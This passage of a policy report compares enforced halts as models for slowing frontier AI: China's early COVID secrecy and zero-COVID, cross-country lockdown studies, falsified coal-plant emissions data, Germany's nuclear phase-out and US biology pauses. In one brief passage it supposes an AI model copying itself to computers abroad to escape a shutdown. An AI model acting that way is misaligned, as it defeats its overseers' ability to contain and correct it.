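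Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, a review of the paper, identifies several weaknesses in the model. The model assumes that patients infect nobody once doctors have identified them, and it implies that China detected more than half of all infections, which is probably an overestimate. It also groups many separate measures together because China introduced them at almost the same time.

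The three-week scenario is also politically unrealistic. It would have required a lockdown on about 2 January, when Wuhan had identified only about 44 patients, and few governments would have confined millions of people on that evidence. The one-week scenario, starting on 16 January, is a better guide to what China lost by waiting, because by then its leaders had told health officials to prepare for a pandemic.

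### Local officials, Beijing and scientific doubt

The Congressional Research Service could not establish who decided to withhold information. Local officials had an obvious motive, since the gaps in Wuhan's reports coincided with two political meetings. They set narrow criteria for confirming cases and obstructed doctors who tried to report others. In February the Communist Party removed the party secretaries of Wuhan and Hubei, which put the blame on local leaders.

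But Beijing was responsible for some of the most damaging decisions. The National Health Commission issued the order not to publish the genome, and the silence after 14 January followed a teleconference held to pass on instructions from Xi and other top leaders. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said national law prevented him from disclosing information without authorisation. In Shenzhen, far from Wuhan, the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung found six infected members of one family and said he told disease-control offices at every level, including Beijing, but China CDC's internal figures did not include these cases.

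Scientific uncertainty accounts for part of the delay. Beijing's first two expert teams found no clear evidence of human transmission, but they looked mainly for severe pneumonia in people who had visited a Wuhan seafood market. They were therefore bound to miss people with mild symptoms and those who had caught the virus elsewhere. Later studies linked only 55% to 66% of early confirmed cases to the market.

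Some experts defend the government's caution. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, told AP that a false alarm can damage officials' credibility and make it harder to mobilise the public later. Ray Yip, a former head of the US CDC's China office, considered waiting until 20 January to warn the public reasonable, since officials were already acting in private.

*How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), an international review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, also warns against judging early decisions with hindsight. But it argues that governments should assume a new respiratory disease can spread between people until they have evidence that it does not.

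Uncertainty may excuse much of the hesitation in early January, but it does not excuse telling the public on 15 January that the risk was low while officials were preparing for a pandemic. Officials had created some of the uncertainty themselves, since more than half a dozen health workers had already caught the virus while the second expert team was in Wuhan.

Under centralised control, a mayor whose career depended on his superiors, and who faced no free press or election, was safest waiting for permission. The damage therefore came mainly from the lack of outside accountability. The state's power over hospitals and residents helped once its leaders decided to act.

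Even so, China shared information faster than it had during SARS, and leaks from Wuhan made the outbreak public within a day of the first notices. In February 2020 Xi called the epidemic "a major test" of the country's system of government and demanded better early warning and a clearer chain of command. Yang argues that the reforms that followed concentrated on technical and legal gaps and did not change the political incentives that had caused the delay. The legislature did not pass the two most important legal changes until 2025.

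### Warnings that open societies ignored

Governments outside China had plenty of warning by the end of January 2020. Wuhan's lockdown was on television worldwide, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 confirmed cases in 18 countries outside China. The Independent Panel calls February "a lost month" because most governments waited to act until the virus was spreading widely at home and hospitals were filling up.

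Robert Redfield, the head of the US disease agency, heard about the outbreak directly from Gao on 3 January. The United States confirmed its first case on 21 January and restricted travel from China from 2 February, but President Trump did not declare a national emergency until 13 March. Trump had dismissed the disease as nothing to worry about despite warnings from his own staff, and the government had sent out faulty test kits. Italy reported its first cases on 31 January and imposed strict national measures on 10 March.

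These delays were longer than the 27 days between the first hospital alarms in Wuhan and the lockdown. The comparison is rough, because an American emergency declaration was much milder than a Chinese lockdown, and Wuhan already had a large outbreak. China had also given WHO incomplete data on patients, which made the danger harder to assess. But the incomplete data could not justify waiting through February, after China had confirmed human-to-human transmission and shut down one of its largest cities.

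Some governments responded early. Taiwan, a democracy, had announced by 1 January that it would screen travellers. Thailand activated its emergency centre by 4 January, and Viet Nam's one-party government ordered an action plan on 16 January. The Independent Panel notes that most early responders had experienced SARS or MERS, another coronavirus disease. Formal measures of preparedness predicted responses poorly, since the United States ranked first in the Global Health Security Index, an international scorecard. A government could likewise have impressive AI testing rules and still fail to act on a bad result.

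### If an AI danger grew as quickly

When an outbreak triples every week, a government that notices it three weeks late faces about 27 times as many cases. China could still bring the epidemic under control at home, because people who stay indoors infect fewer others, but it could not undo the spread abroad.

A state that learned of an AI danger late could still contain it by force, but only while the danger remained in places the state controlled. If a problem appeared during a training run lasting months, the Chinese government could learn of it weeks late and still cut the power. Cutting the power would not help if the developer had already published the model's parameters, or if the model had copied itself to computers abroad. Copying software can take minutes, so a six-day silence could make a containable problem permanent.

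The threat of forceful action can also delay warnings, because managers who expect the government to close their company over a bad test result may wait for more evidence before reporting it. If the government's first response were a short, reversible pause, staff would need less certainty before speaking up.

Democracies would need to act on warnings faster, or they could still be debating what to do when it is too late to contain the danger. One way is to decide in advance which test results require a pause and who can order it, much as Congress gave the president power over industrial priorities before the 1942 halt to civilian car production.

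## What pandemic and pollution studies say about enforcement in autocracies and democracies

Comparing China's lockdown of Wuhan with other governments' inaction in February 2020 can't show which kind of state enforces better, because a country's response may also depend on its wealth, its administrators and its experience of earlier epidemics. Researchers have tried to separate these causes from the political system by comparing many countries during the pandemic. Others have compared cities and power plants within China, where the political system is the same everywhere but the pressure to comply differs.

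### Lockdown rules and actual travel

In *Disease and democracy*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2023) compared lockdown rules with people's movements in more than 130 countries. They found that autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns and relied more on contact tracing, but did not reduce travel more effectively. People in democracies complied better with their countries' rules.

The researchers' first estimates, from 2020, covered 111 countries up to late April of that year. They used a daily index of how strict each government's rules were and location data from Google users' phones. As cases rose, autocracies tightened their rules about 17% more than democracies did. But a 10% increase in strictness reduced movement by about 5% on average and by only about 4% in autocracies.

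The difference remained when the researchers controlled for state capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. But they measured capacity by the armed forces' share of the workforce, which is a better measure of how many soldiers a government can put on the streets than of how well its officials work.

Google publishes no such movement data for China, so the study provides no direct evidence about the most important autocracy for AI. The strictness index also records what governments ordered, whether or not anyone enforced it. In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers warned that their correlations do not prove that democracy caused the better compliance.

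### How quickly governments acted

Democracies may be slower to adopt emergency measures. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, studied when 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted measures such as school closures between January and March 2020. On any given day, a country that scored one point higher on a 100-point democracy index was about 6% less likely to adopt a measure it did not yet have, with a margin of error from almost zero to 12%. The average score was 83, so the study mostly compares strong democracies with slightly weaker ones. It also measures when governments adopted rules, not whether people obeyed them.

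Neighbouring countries' decisions had a clearer influence. Each earlier adoption of a measure in the same region made a country about 32% more likely to adopt it on a given day, and the strongest democracies responded most to their neighbours. Almost 80% of the countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, although the virus had spread much further in some than in others. If governments treated AI the same way, democracies might be slow to move first and then follow one another quickly.

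Studies of more countries have had mixed results on how quickly democracies and autocracies imposed restrictions. Sorsa and Kivikoski (2023), in *COVID-19 and democracy*, reviewed 94 articles from the first two years of the pandemic. Among them, Lins and colleagues (2020) found that the political system made no major difference to how soon 168 countries adopted strict isolation measures. Chiplunkar and Das (2021) found that non-democracies had stricter rules before their first case, but that democracies closed the gap within a week of their own first case.

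*Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission* reports that less democratic countries acted earlier on average. Official preparedness made more difference, but countries with above-average preparedness scores were unexpectedly slower, taking 22 days to act after their first case, while the others took 10. Any autocratic advantage in speed was therefore probably small, though acting a week earlier matters when cases triple in that time.

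### The deaths that autocracies did not report

By official figures, autocracies did much better at preventing deaths. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) compares these figures with excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected from earlier years. It uses The Economist's estimates for up to 175 countries, from the start of the pandemic up to September 2021. The last column below is the sum of the paper's two averages.

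| Deaths per 100,000 people | Officially reported | Unreported | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More democratic countries | 116 | 51 | about 167 |
| More autocratic countries | 39 | 152 | about 191 |

Democracies reported three times as many deaths as autocracies but probably had slightly fewer. Knutsen and Kolvani found no clear relationship between democracy alone and estimated total deaths after allowing for wealth, age and other differences. Neumayer and Plümper (2022) likewise conclude in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* that any autocratic advantage probably exists only in the official counts.

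An article on Transforming Society argues that autocracies did have an advantage, with fewer Covid-19 deaths up to September 2020 even after adjustments for government transparency, testing and the quality of death records. But those adjustments were made to official Covid-19 counts to account for likely misreporting. Excess deaths don't depend on those counts if a country keeps reliable records of all deaths. Many poor autocracies do not, so The Economist had to estimate their excess deaths with a statistical model. Some of the model's inputs describe political systems, which could have influenced Knutsen and Kolvani's result.

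### Separating regime type from state capacity

State capacity was more strongly associated with deaths than democracy was. Knutsen and Kolvani measured state capacity by how impartially officials apply the rules. Moving from the lowest to the highest score was associated with about 320 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. A different index of state capacity gave similar results.

Capacity and democracy also seemed to reinforce each other. Democracy was associated with fewer deaths only where officials were at least about as impartial as in Mexico or Poland. Where capacity was lowest, democracy may have been associated with more deaths. In the most autocratic countries, higher capacity made no detectable difference to deaths. One possible reason is that capable officials help the public less when their superiors prefer good news to accurate information.

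A newer study also points to the quality of administration. Brown, Dattilo and Rockey (2025) examined excess deaths in 162 countries in 2020 in *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*. They had dozens of possible explanations and relatively few countries, so they could not test everything in one model. Instead, they searched many combinations of explanations and gave more weight to those that predicted deaths well.

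The rule of law appeared in nearly all the successful combinations. Countries with a stronger rule of law had fewer deaths, even after the researchers controlled for the policies each government adopted. Brown and colleagues infer that these countries carried out their policies better. An index of public accountability did no better than chance, but accountable governments also tend to have a strong rule of law, so the method may have attributed the effect of one to the other. The study covers only the first year and cannot establish causes.

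Public trust may also affect compliance, but the evidence is inconsistent. *The impact of social cohesion and risk communication on excess mortality* cites a study of 177 countries in which trust in government and in other people was associated with lower infection rates, but its own data showed no link between social ties and infections. *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that German states with more trust in institutions had lower excess mortality in the first year, but that it then rose faster there than in other states.

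Sorsa and Kivikoski's review also cites more direct evidence of an autocratic advantage. Chen and colleagues (2022) found that in 136 countries, restrictions reduced infections and deaths more where trust was higher and democracy weaker. But if autocracies hid cases and deaths, their restrictions would seem more effective than they were. The evidence on travel is more convincing because it comes from phone location data, which are harder for a government to alter.

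These studies suggest that competent and impartial officials matter more for enforcing an AI slowdown than a government's freedom from elections and courts. They are only indirect evidence, because a lockdown needs the cooperation of millions of people, while a halt to frontier training needs the obedience of a few companies that the state can watch closely.

### Zero-COVID and its sudden end

China's zero-COVID policy tested whether a centralized state could keep up very disruptive restrictions. After controlling the first outbreak, the government tried for almost three years to stop every later one. Officials tested whole cities, used phone apps to control who could enter buildings, and sent infected people and their contacts into quarantine. In spring 2022 they confined most of Shanghai's 25 million residents to their homes for around two months.

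China's zero-COVID policy depended on the state's ability to enforce rules locally, including through neighbourhood committees that could reach almost every household. The policy became harder to maintain when the more infectious Omicron variant arrived, because each outbreak needed faster and wider restrictions. Local governments had to pay for testing while lockdowns reduced their revenue. The leadership nevertheless reaffirmed the policy at the Communist Party's congress in October 2022.

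On 11 November the government shortened quarantines and told local officials to avoid excessive restrictions, but it still expected them to stop outbreaks. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue, and protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. On 7 December the government abandoned most of the remaining controls. The protests probably hastened the decision, but the economy was weak and the virus was already spreading beyond officials' control, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

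China was badly prepared for the end of its zero-COVID policy. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose, and hospitals had little time to prepare for the wave of infections. The government reported about 60,000 COVID-related hospital deaths in the first five weeks. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in two months. The estimate is based on university obituaries and internet searches, so its range is wide, from about 0.7 million to 4.4 million.

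Even so, the policy probably saved many lives by delaying most infections until vaccines were available. *Democracies are better at managing pandemics than autocracies* (2024), by the commercial health-data company Airfinity, puts China's excess deaths at 72 per 100,000 people, or about a million in all. That is among the lowest rates in the comparison, although Airfinity found that democracies generally did better.

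Zero-COVID shows that China can keep up an expensive restriction for years when its top leaders are committed to it. But relying on that commitment made a gradual exit harder, because officials had little room to argue publicly for one while the leadership defended the policy, and no legislature could require a plan. New Zealand, a democracy, also tried to eliminate the virus, but from October 2021 it relaxed its controls in stages while vaccinating about nine in ten eligible people.

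An AI halt could end just as suddenly if the leadership decided that its economic cost was too high or that a rival was cheating. By then, developers might have better chips and training methods, and could use them all at once. During the halt, a government would need to decide which safety tests developers must pass before they resume, and which activities they could resume first.

### How campaigns work and why they fade

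Zero-COVID lasted unusually long. Chinese campaigns against pollution usually last weeks or months. The leadership declares a target urgent, and provinces turn it into quotas and deadlines. Agencies that normally protect their own jurisdiction lend staff to a joint team, and higher officials send inspectors and punish those who fall short. The campaign temporarily solves the problem that Lieberthal and Lampton described, because no ministry wants to bargain over the leadership's first priority.

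Campaigns favour measures that show results quickly. An official with a month to clean the air can close a factory or keep cars off the road, but cannot fit every power station with new equipment. When the campaign ends, borrowed staff return to their normal work and the factory can reopen. Its owner has less reason to pay for permanent improvements if past campaigns ended after a few weeks.

Before the 2008 Olympics, the authorities closed or moved polluting plants around Beijing and restricted traffic. In *The Promise of Beijing* (2013), Chen, Jin and colleagues compared official pollution figures with satellite measurements to check whether the air had improved. Both showed cleaner air during the Games and for a short time afterwards, but much of the improvement had gone by October 2009. Officials again closed factories and restricted cars when Beijing hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic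 Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2014. Residents called the clear skies "APEC blue" and used the phrase for things beautiful but short-lived.

A campaign could therefore be a good way to stop an AI training run for a few weeks while experts examine a dangerous test result. A longer slowdown would need permanent inspectors with their own budget, who would keep checking after the leadership had moved on. Otherwise developers could switch off their machines until the inspectors left, as some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang apparently did.

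### Power plants that reported cleaner smoke

A government can also appear to meet a target by reporting figures that are better than the real ones. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked for this with data from 256 coal power plants in four provinces. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, a harmful gas, and the plants had to publish hourly readings of its concentration in their chimneys. From July 2014 the government cut the limit from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in less polluted regions, and to 50 in crowded and heavily polluted areas, which it called key regions.

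The researchers compared the plants' readings with NASA satellite measurements of the surrounding air. They used only 35 fairly isolated plants because a satellite cannot easily separate one plant's pollution from its neighbours'. They measured changes in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small. A fall of 51 log points is a fall of about 40%.

| Region | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Change reported by plants (log points) | Change seen by satellite (log points) |
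|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted regions | 200 | −32.5 | −20.8 |
| Key regions | 50 | −50.9 | +0.4 |

Where the limit was milder, satellite data matched a large part of the improvement that plants reported. In the key regions, plants reported an even larger fall in pollution, but satellites detected none. Karplus and colleagues think it plausible that managers falsified readings or left out bad ones. After gaps in the data, which averaged 19 days, plants in the key regions reported much better compliance. Plants may also have shifted work to dirtier boilers that had no monitors. The researchers found no sign that other nearby industry had become dirtier and hidden a real improvement.

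The sample is small, with only about seven of the 35 isolated plants in key regions, judging by the number of monthly readings. If the satellite data had matched the same share of the reported fall there as elsewhere, they would have shown a drop of about 33 log points. The margin of error rules out a drop of more than about 19, so the mismatch is probably real, although the reported fall is itself a rough estimate. False reporting was also far from universal, since nearly half of the plants in key regions were still reporting emissions above the new limit as of June 2016.

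### How an order becomes compliance on paper

False data can arise even when no one in the central government wants it. Suppose a county has one old plant, which heats the town and emits 120 milligrams per cubic metre. The central government orders it to reach 50 by July. New equipment would be expensive and take a year to install. The county's leader wants a promotion, which depends partly on meeting the target, but closing the plant would leave the town without heat and the county without an important taxpayer.

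The plant's manager can report the true figure and pay a fine of 100,000 yuan a month, or falsely report 48. If inspectors catch a false reading one month in ten and the fine for lying is 50,000 yuan, lying costs an average of 5,000 yuan a month. The county's environmental office could look more closely, but it depends on the county leader for its budget and staff. The office passes the reported figure to the province, which tells the capital that the plant has complied, even though the air is as dirty as before.

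Doubling the fine for excess pollution would increase the incentive to lie, because honest reporting would then cost 200,000 yuan while lying would still cost 5,000. If the fine stayed the same and inspectors caught no more false readings, the penalty for lying would have to exceed 1 million yuan to make honesty cheaper. China's actual penalties for falsifying data were historically lower than those for breaking the limit, according to Karplus and colleagues.

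A cap on AI training could fail in the same way. A developer would report how much computing power its training runs had used, and city officials would check the report. Those officials might have promised the central government full compliance but also want to keep the company in their city. Stricter orders from the central government would increase the pressure on both the developer and the officials to produce an acceptable number.

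False figures are a wider problem in autocracies. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compared countries' reported economic growth with satellite measurements of changes in their night-time lights. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so an economy that really grew by 2% would report about 2.7%. Lights are an imperfect measure of output, and the 35% estimate is an average, so it cannot show whether a particular government lied.

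Democracies can also promise more than they achieve, and although a free press can expose the gap, it cannot make a government close it. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, Bättig and Bernauer (2009) studied climate policy in 185 countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that democracies made stronger political commitments, but that democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous.

### Who controls the monitor

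The Chinese government partly solved its reporting problem from 2012 by installing city air-quality monitors that sent readings automatically to the central authorities, instead of relying on local officials. Greenstone, He, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and just after each city made the change. Reported levels of PM10, a common type of particle pollution, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Cities made the change on different dates, so a sudden worsening of the air is unlikely to explain the rise. Local officials had probably been reporting the air as cleaner than it was. After the change, residents searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false figures had kept them from protecting themselves.

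A centralized state can therefore improve its own information without becoming a democracy, if its leaders want accurate figures and can bypass the officials who benefit from false ones. Automation alone isn't enough, since the power plants' monitors were also automatic but were operated by the plants themselves. City monitors could be tampered with too. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked one monitor's air intake with cotton yarn to improve its readings.

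In an AI slowdown, the closest equivalent would be power meters and chip monitors that send data straight to a national regulator. The regulator could compare this data with electricity bills and chip sales, as Karplus and colleagues compared chimney readings with satellite data. But inspectors would still need the developer's own records to tell whether chips were training a model or serving customers, and those records are easier to falsify than an electricity bill.

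## Germany's shutdown of nuclear reactors after Fukushima

At the start of 2011, Germany's 17 nuclear reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity. They were licensed and earned good profits, and parliament had just allowed them to run longer. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant that March, the government took the oldest reactors offline within days. The last three closed in April 2023. German governments answered to voters, coalition partners and judges throughout, so the case tests whether a democracy can quickly stop a lawful, profitable industry and keep it stopped.

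### From extension to phase-out in eight months

Germany first decided to give up nuclear power in 2002, under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. The law gave each reactor a fixed allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years, but set no closing date, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition raised these allowances enough to keep reactors running for an average of 12 more years, and the extension took effect on 14 December.

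On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactor cores melted. Five days later, Germany's environment ministry gave notice of a three-month moratorium that required the seven reactors started up in or before 1980 to stop. None of them ran again, because a phase-out law ended their right to produce electricity on 6 August. The law also closed Krümmel, a newer reactor with a history of long stoppages, and cancelled the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes. It gave the other nine reactors staggered closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

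The companies kept to this schedule. Only three reactors remained after the December 2021 closures, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). When Germany lost most of its Russian gas in 2022, parliament let these three run through the winter. They shut down on 15 April 2023, three and a half months later than scheduled.

### Why the government could act so fast

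Merkel's government ordered the moratorium under the existing Atomic Energy Act, which let regulators temporarily shut down a reactor if they suspected a danger from radiation. Congress had similarly delegated powers before the 1942 halt in civilian car production. German states supervise reactors on the federal government's behalf, so five state governments had to cooperate. They might have bargained, as Chinese ministries and provinces often do, but Merkel's party or its Bavarian ally led all five.

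The order was also easy to enforce because four companies ran the reactors, all at known sites, and grid operators could see at once whether a plant was producing electricity.

Public opinion pushed the government to act. In 1975, protesters had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, and their movement helped create the Green party five years later. After Fukushima the protests grew again. Baden-Württemberg, home to two of the oldest reactors, was due to vote on 27 March. Merkel's party had governed the state for almost 60 years but lost it to a coalition led by the Greens. The election probably made the government decide sooner, although elections can also make leaders put off costly decisions. An AI accident might not have the same effect in a country without an established protest movement.

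### What the courts changed

RWE, one of the four companies, shut its Biblis A reactor immediately but sued in April 2011. In February 2013, a court in the state of Hesse ruled the closure order illegal because the state had not given RWE enough chance to respond, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*. The court also found that the state had no legal grounds for the order, as Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules* reported. The Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's appeals that December. By then the phase-out law had ended Biblis's right to operate, so RWE could seek damages but not a restart.

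EnBW and E.ON, two other operators, did not challenge the moratorium in court at the time, and both lost their claims for damages in 2016. EnBW had asked for €261 million. DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* reports that the judge said the company had not immediately used "all legal means available to avert any damage". Under German law, challenging an official order normally suspends it until a court rules, so the companies might have kept their reactors running for much of the moratorium. The government got such quick compliance partly because neither company challenged the order.

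The Constitutional Court largely upheld the phase-out law in December 2016. It held that parliament had not expropriated the companies, since the state had acquired nothing from them. The judges accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors. But they reasoned that when a technology has a very small chance of doing enormous damage, parliament may respond to a change in the public's willingness to accept the risk. A legislature could use the same reasoning to restrict frontier AI without proving that a disaster was likely, if judges agreed that AI posed this kind of risk.

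The court objected to two parts of the law. RWE and Vattenfall, the fourth operator, could no longer use up their 2002 allowances, although their competitors could. The law also provided no compensation for investments that companies made between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011 because of the extension, according to the court's summary, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). The judges left the closing dates in force and gave parliament until June 2018 to correct the law. Parliament passed an amendment that year, but it never took effect, according to the court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020).

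In March 2021 the government and the companies settled all their disputes, including an international arbitration case. The government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.43 billion and RWE €880 million, according to NucNet's *Government agrees nuclear phaseout compensation with energy companies* (2021). The settlement ended ten years of litigation without changing the reactors' closing dates.

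That price was low because the court let parliament repeal the 2010 extension without compensating the companies for the lost output. They had done nothing to earn the extension and had relied on it for only a few months. The repeal cancelled 1,804 million megawatt-hours of output. According to the German Environment Ministry, the government paid Vattenfall €33.22 for each megawatt-hour that two of its reactors could no longer produce. At that rate, compensation for the repeal would have cost about €60 billion. This figure overstates the companies' loss, because they would have earned much of the money many years later and paid to keep old reactors running. A government could limit the cost of an AI halt in a similar way by warning developers, before they invest, that permission to train may not last.

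### Coal in place of reactors

The whole compensation settlement was less than even the lowest estimate of the phase-out's social cost for one year. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how the electricity system would have run if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had stayed open. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost output, at an estimated social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from burning fossil fuels killed more people.

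In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues had put the cost at $12 billion a year. The paper also estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. The published range is a better guide to the cost, but it does not necessarily imply fewer deaths, because the total also depends on the monetary value researchers assign to a life. Replacing reactors with coal also raised carbon dioxide emissions. A large German reactor produced about 10 million megawatt-hours a year, and generating that much electricity from coal emits roughly 8 to 11 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

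Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. Supporters of the phase-out can reply that average losses are a poor measure of an accident that might force people to abandon a region for decades. That is a reason to give up nuclear power eventually, but not to close reactors before coal plants. Germany could have avoided many of the pollution deaths by closing coal plants first, though the risk of a nuclear accident would have lasted some years longer.

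The government had also decided in a hurry. It ordered the moratorium without independent regulatory advice on the plants' safety, according to *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* in World Nuclear News, an outlet that speaks for the nuclear industry. By spring 2023 about two-thirds of Germans opposed the final closures, according to a YouGov poll cited in oEnergetice.cz's *German chancellor*. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz, from Merkel's party, called the phase-out "a serious strategic mistake", as Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout* reported.

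A government slowing AI could also halt the wrong developers. If it stopped the ones easiest to regulate, their customers might switch to foreign or open-weight models with weaker safeguards, much as the German grid switched from nuclear power to coal. A halt could also delay medical and scientific advances, and the people who would have benefited might never know what they had missed. Officials could use a short first pause to estimate these harms before deciding on a longer one.

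### Japan's stoppage without a phase-out law

Japan stopped far more reactors than Germany did, and it never passed a law to close them. Operators had to shut each reactor for a routine inspection about every 13 months. After Fukushima, local leaders were reluctant to let reactors restart, and operators needed their consent by custom, though not by law. The reactors that had survived the earthquake therefore stopped one after another, and the last of the country's 54 went offline on 5 May 2012. Nuclear power had supplied nearly 30% of Japan's electricity before the accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

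Two reactors ran again for about a year from mid-2012, but lasting restarts began only in 2015, under a new regulator with stricter standards. The regulator cleared two reactors at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in December 2017, and the governor of Niigata prefecture approved their restart in November 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*. Security lapses at the plant caused part of the delay. One of the two began commercial operation in April 2026, according to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association. It was the 15th of Japan's 33 operable reactors to restart, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan’s TEPCO Restarts Nuclear Reactor for First Time Since Fukushima Disaster* (2026).

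By late 2026, Japan had restarted more than a quarter of its original reactors, while Germany had restarted none. Japan's prime minister also wanted to build new ones. Japanese companies had kept many reactors in working order because no law made the closures permanent.

Even so, Japan's reactors restarted slowly, because a hesitant governor could keep a reactor closed by doing nothing. In China, official inaction instead allowed bitcoin miners and tutors to return. Requiring new permission for every large AI training run would work like Japan's restart process, since any delay by the regulator would prolong the slowdown.

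### Why the German halt lasted

A new majority loosened Germany's 2002 phase-out law in 2010, so legislation alone cannot explain why the reactors stayed closed. In 2011, however, the centre-right parties voted for the phase-out alongside the Social Democrats and Greens. The Social Democrats, who had helped start the phase-out, sat in every federal government from the end of 2013 until the last closure. This made them what Tsebelis calls a veto player, because a repeal would have needed their agreement.

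The energy crisis of 2022 was the hardest test of Germany's nuclear shutdown. The Free Democrats, one of the three governing parties, wanted to keep the remaining reactors open for longer, but the Greens resisted. Chancellor Olaf Scholz decided that the reactors would close by April 2023. China's leaders needed no coalition partner's consent, yet they eased their campaign against technology platforms within about two years, as the economy weakened.

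The companies had also lost interest in defending the reactors. Fixed closing dates let them plan fuel and staffing around the end of production, and the settlement removed their remaining reason to sue. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers urged the government to restart reactors, citing a report in which a consultancy and a pro-nuclear group said up to 14 could return. But the managers acknowledged that the operators had no interest in restarting them under current rules.

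By then, every closed reactor was at some stage of decommissioning. Merz had called the phase-out "irreversible" in March and said he regretted it, according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026). He is probably right in practice, because each month of dismantling makes a restart more expensive. Still, Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treated Germany's future course as an open question in December.

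An AI halt would lack this physical protection against reversal. A data centre barred from training models would keep serving customers, and its owner could resume training soon after a repeal. German reactors were also ageing, so the gain from reopening them shrank each year, whereas better chips and methods would make restarting AI training more tempting. A long AI halt would therefore need even broader political support than the German phase-out, or a rule like Japan's that keeps the activity stopped until someone approves a restart.

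## American pauses on risky biological research

Biological research is much harder to police than nuclear power. The German government could tell from the electricity grid whether a reactor was running, but looking at a laboratory building doesn't show an outsider whether the experiments inside are forbidden. Americans have tried to stop some biological research three times since 1974, relying first on scientists' consent and later on the federal government's role as the main funder of research.

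### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. They often used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so some of them feared that an altered strain might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

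The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied. Few laboratories had the necessary skills and materials, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Several signatories had pioneered the technique, and they accepted the same delay they asked of their rivals. The main reward for going ahead was a publication, which would have revealed the breach to journals, colleagues and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded much of the work. Scientists also expected the delay to be short, because the letter called for an international meeting early the next year.

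About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments. The NIH turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The moratorium ended because scientists had found what they considered a safe way to continue, although most of the people judging the risk also wanted to use the technique.

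The guidelines are a condition of NIH funding and apply only to institutions that receive it, according to the agency's comparison of old and new rules (NIH, 2026). Many companies followed them voluntarily. In the late 1970s Congress considered extending the rules to private laboratories but passed no law, and the NIH relaxed them as the experiments caused no known harm. In August 2026 the agency proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards but still apply only to institutions that take NIH money (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

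### The 2014 funding pause

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. Virologists use it to learn which changes might let an animal virus spread among people. In 2012 two groups reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu pass between ferrets through the air, which led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. This moratorium was also voluntary. In 2014 the government intervened because of a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories.

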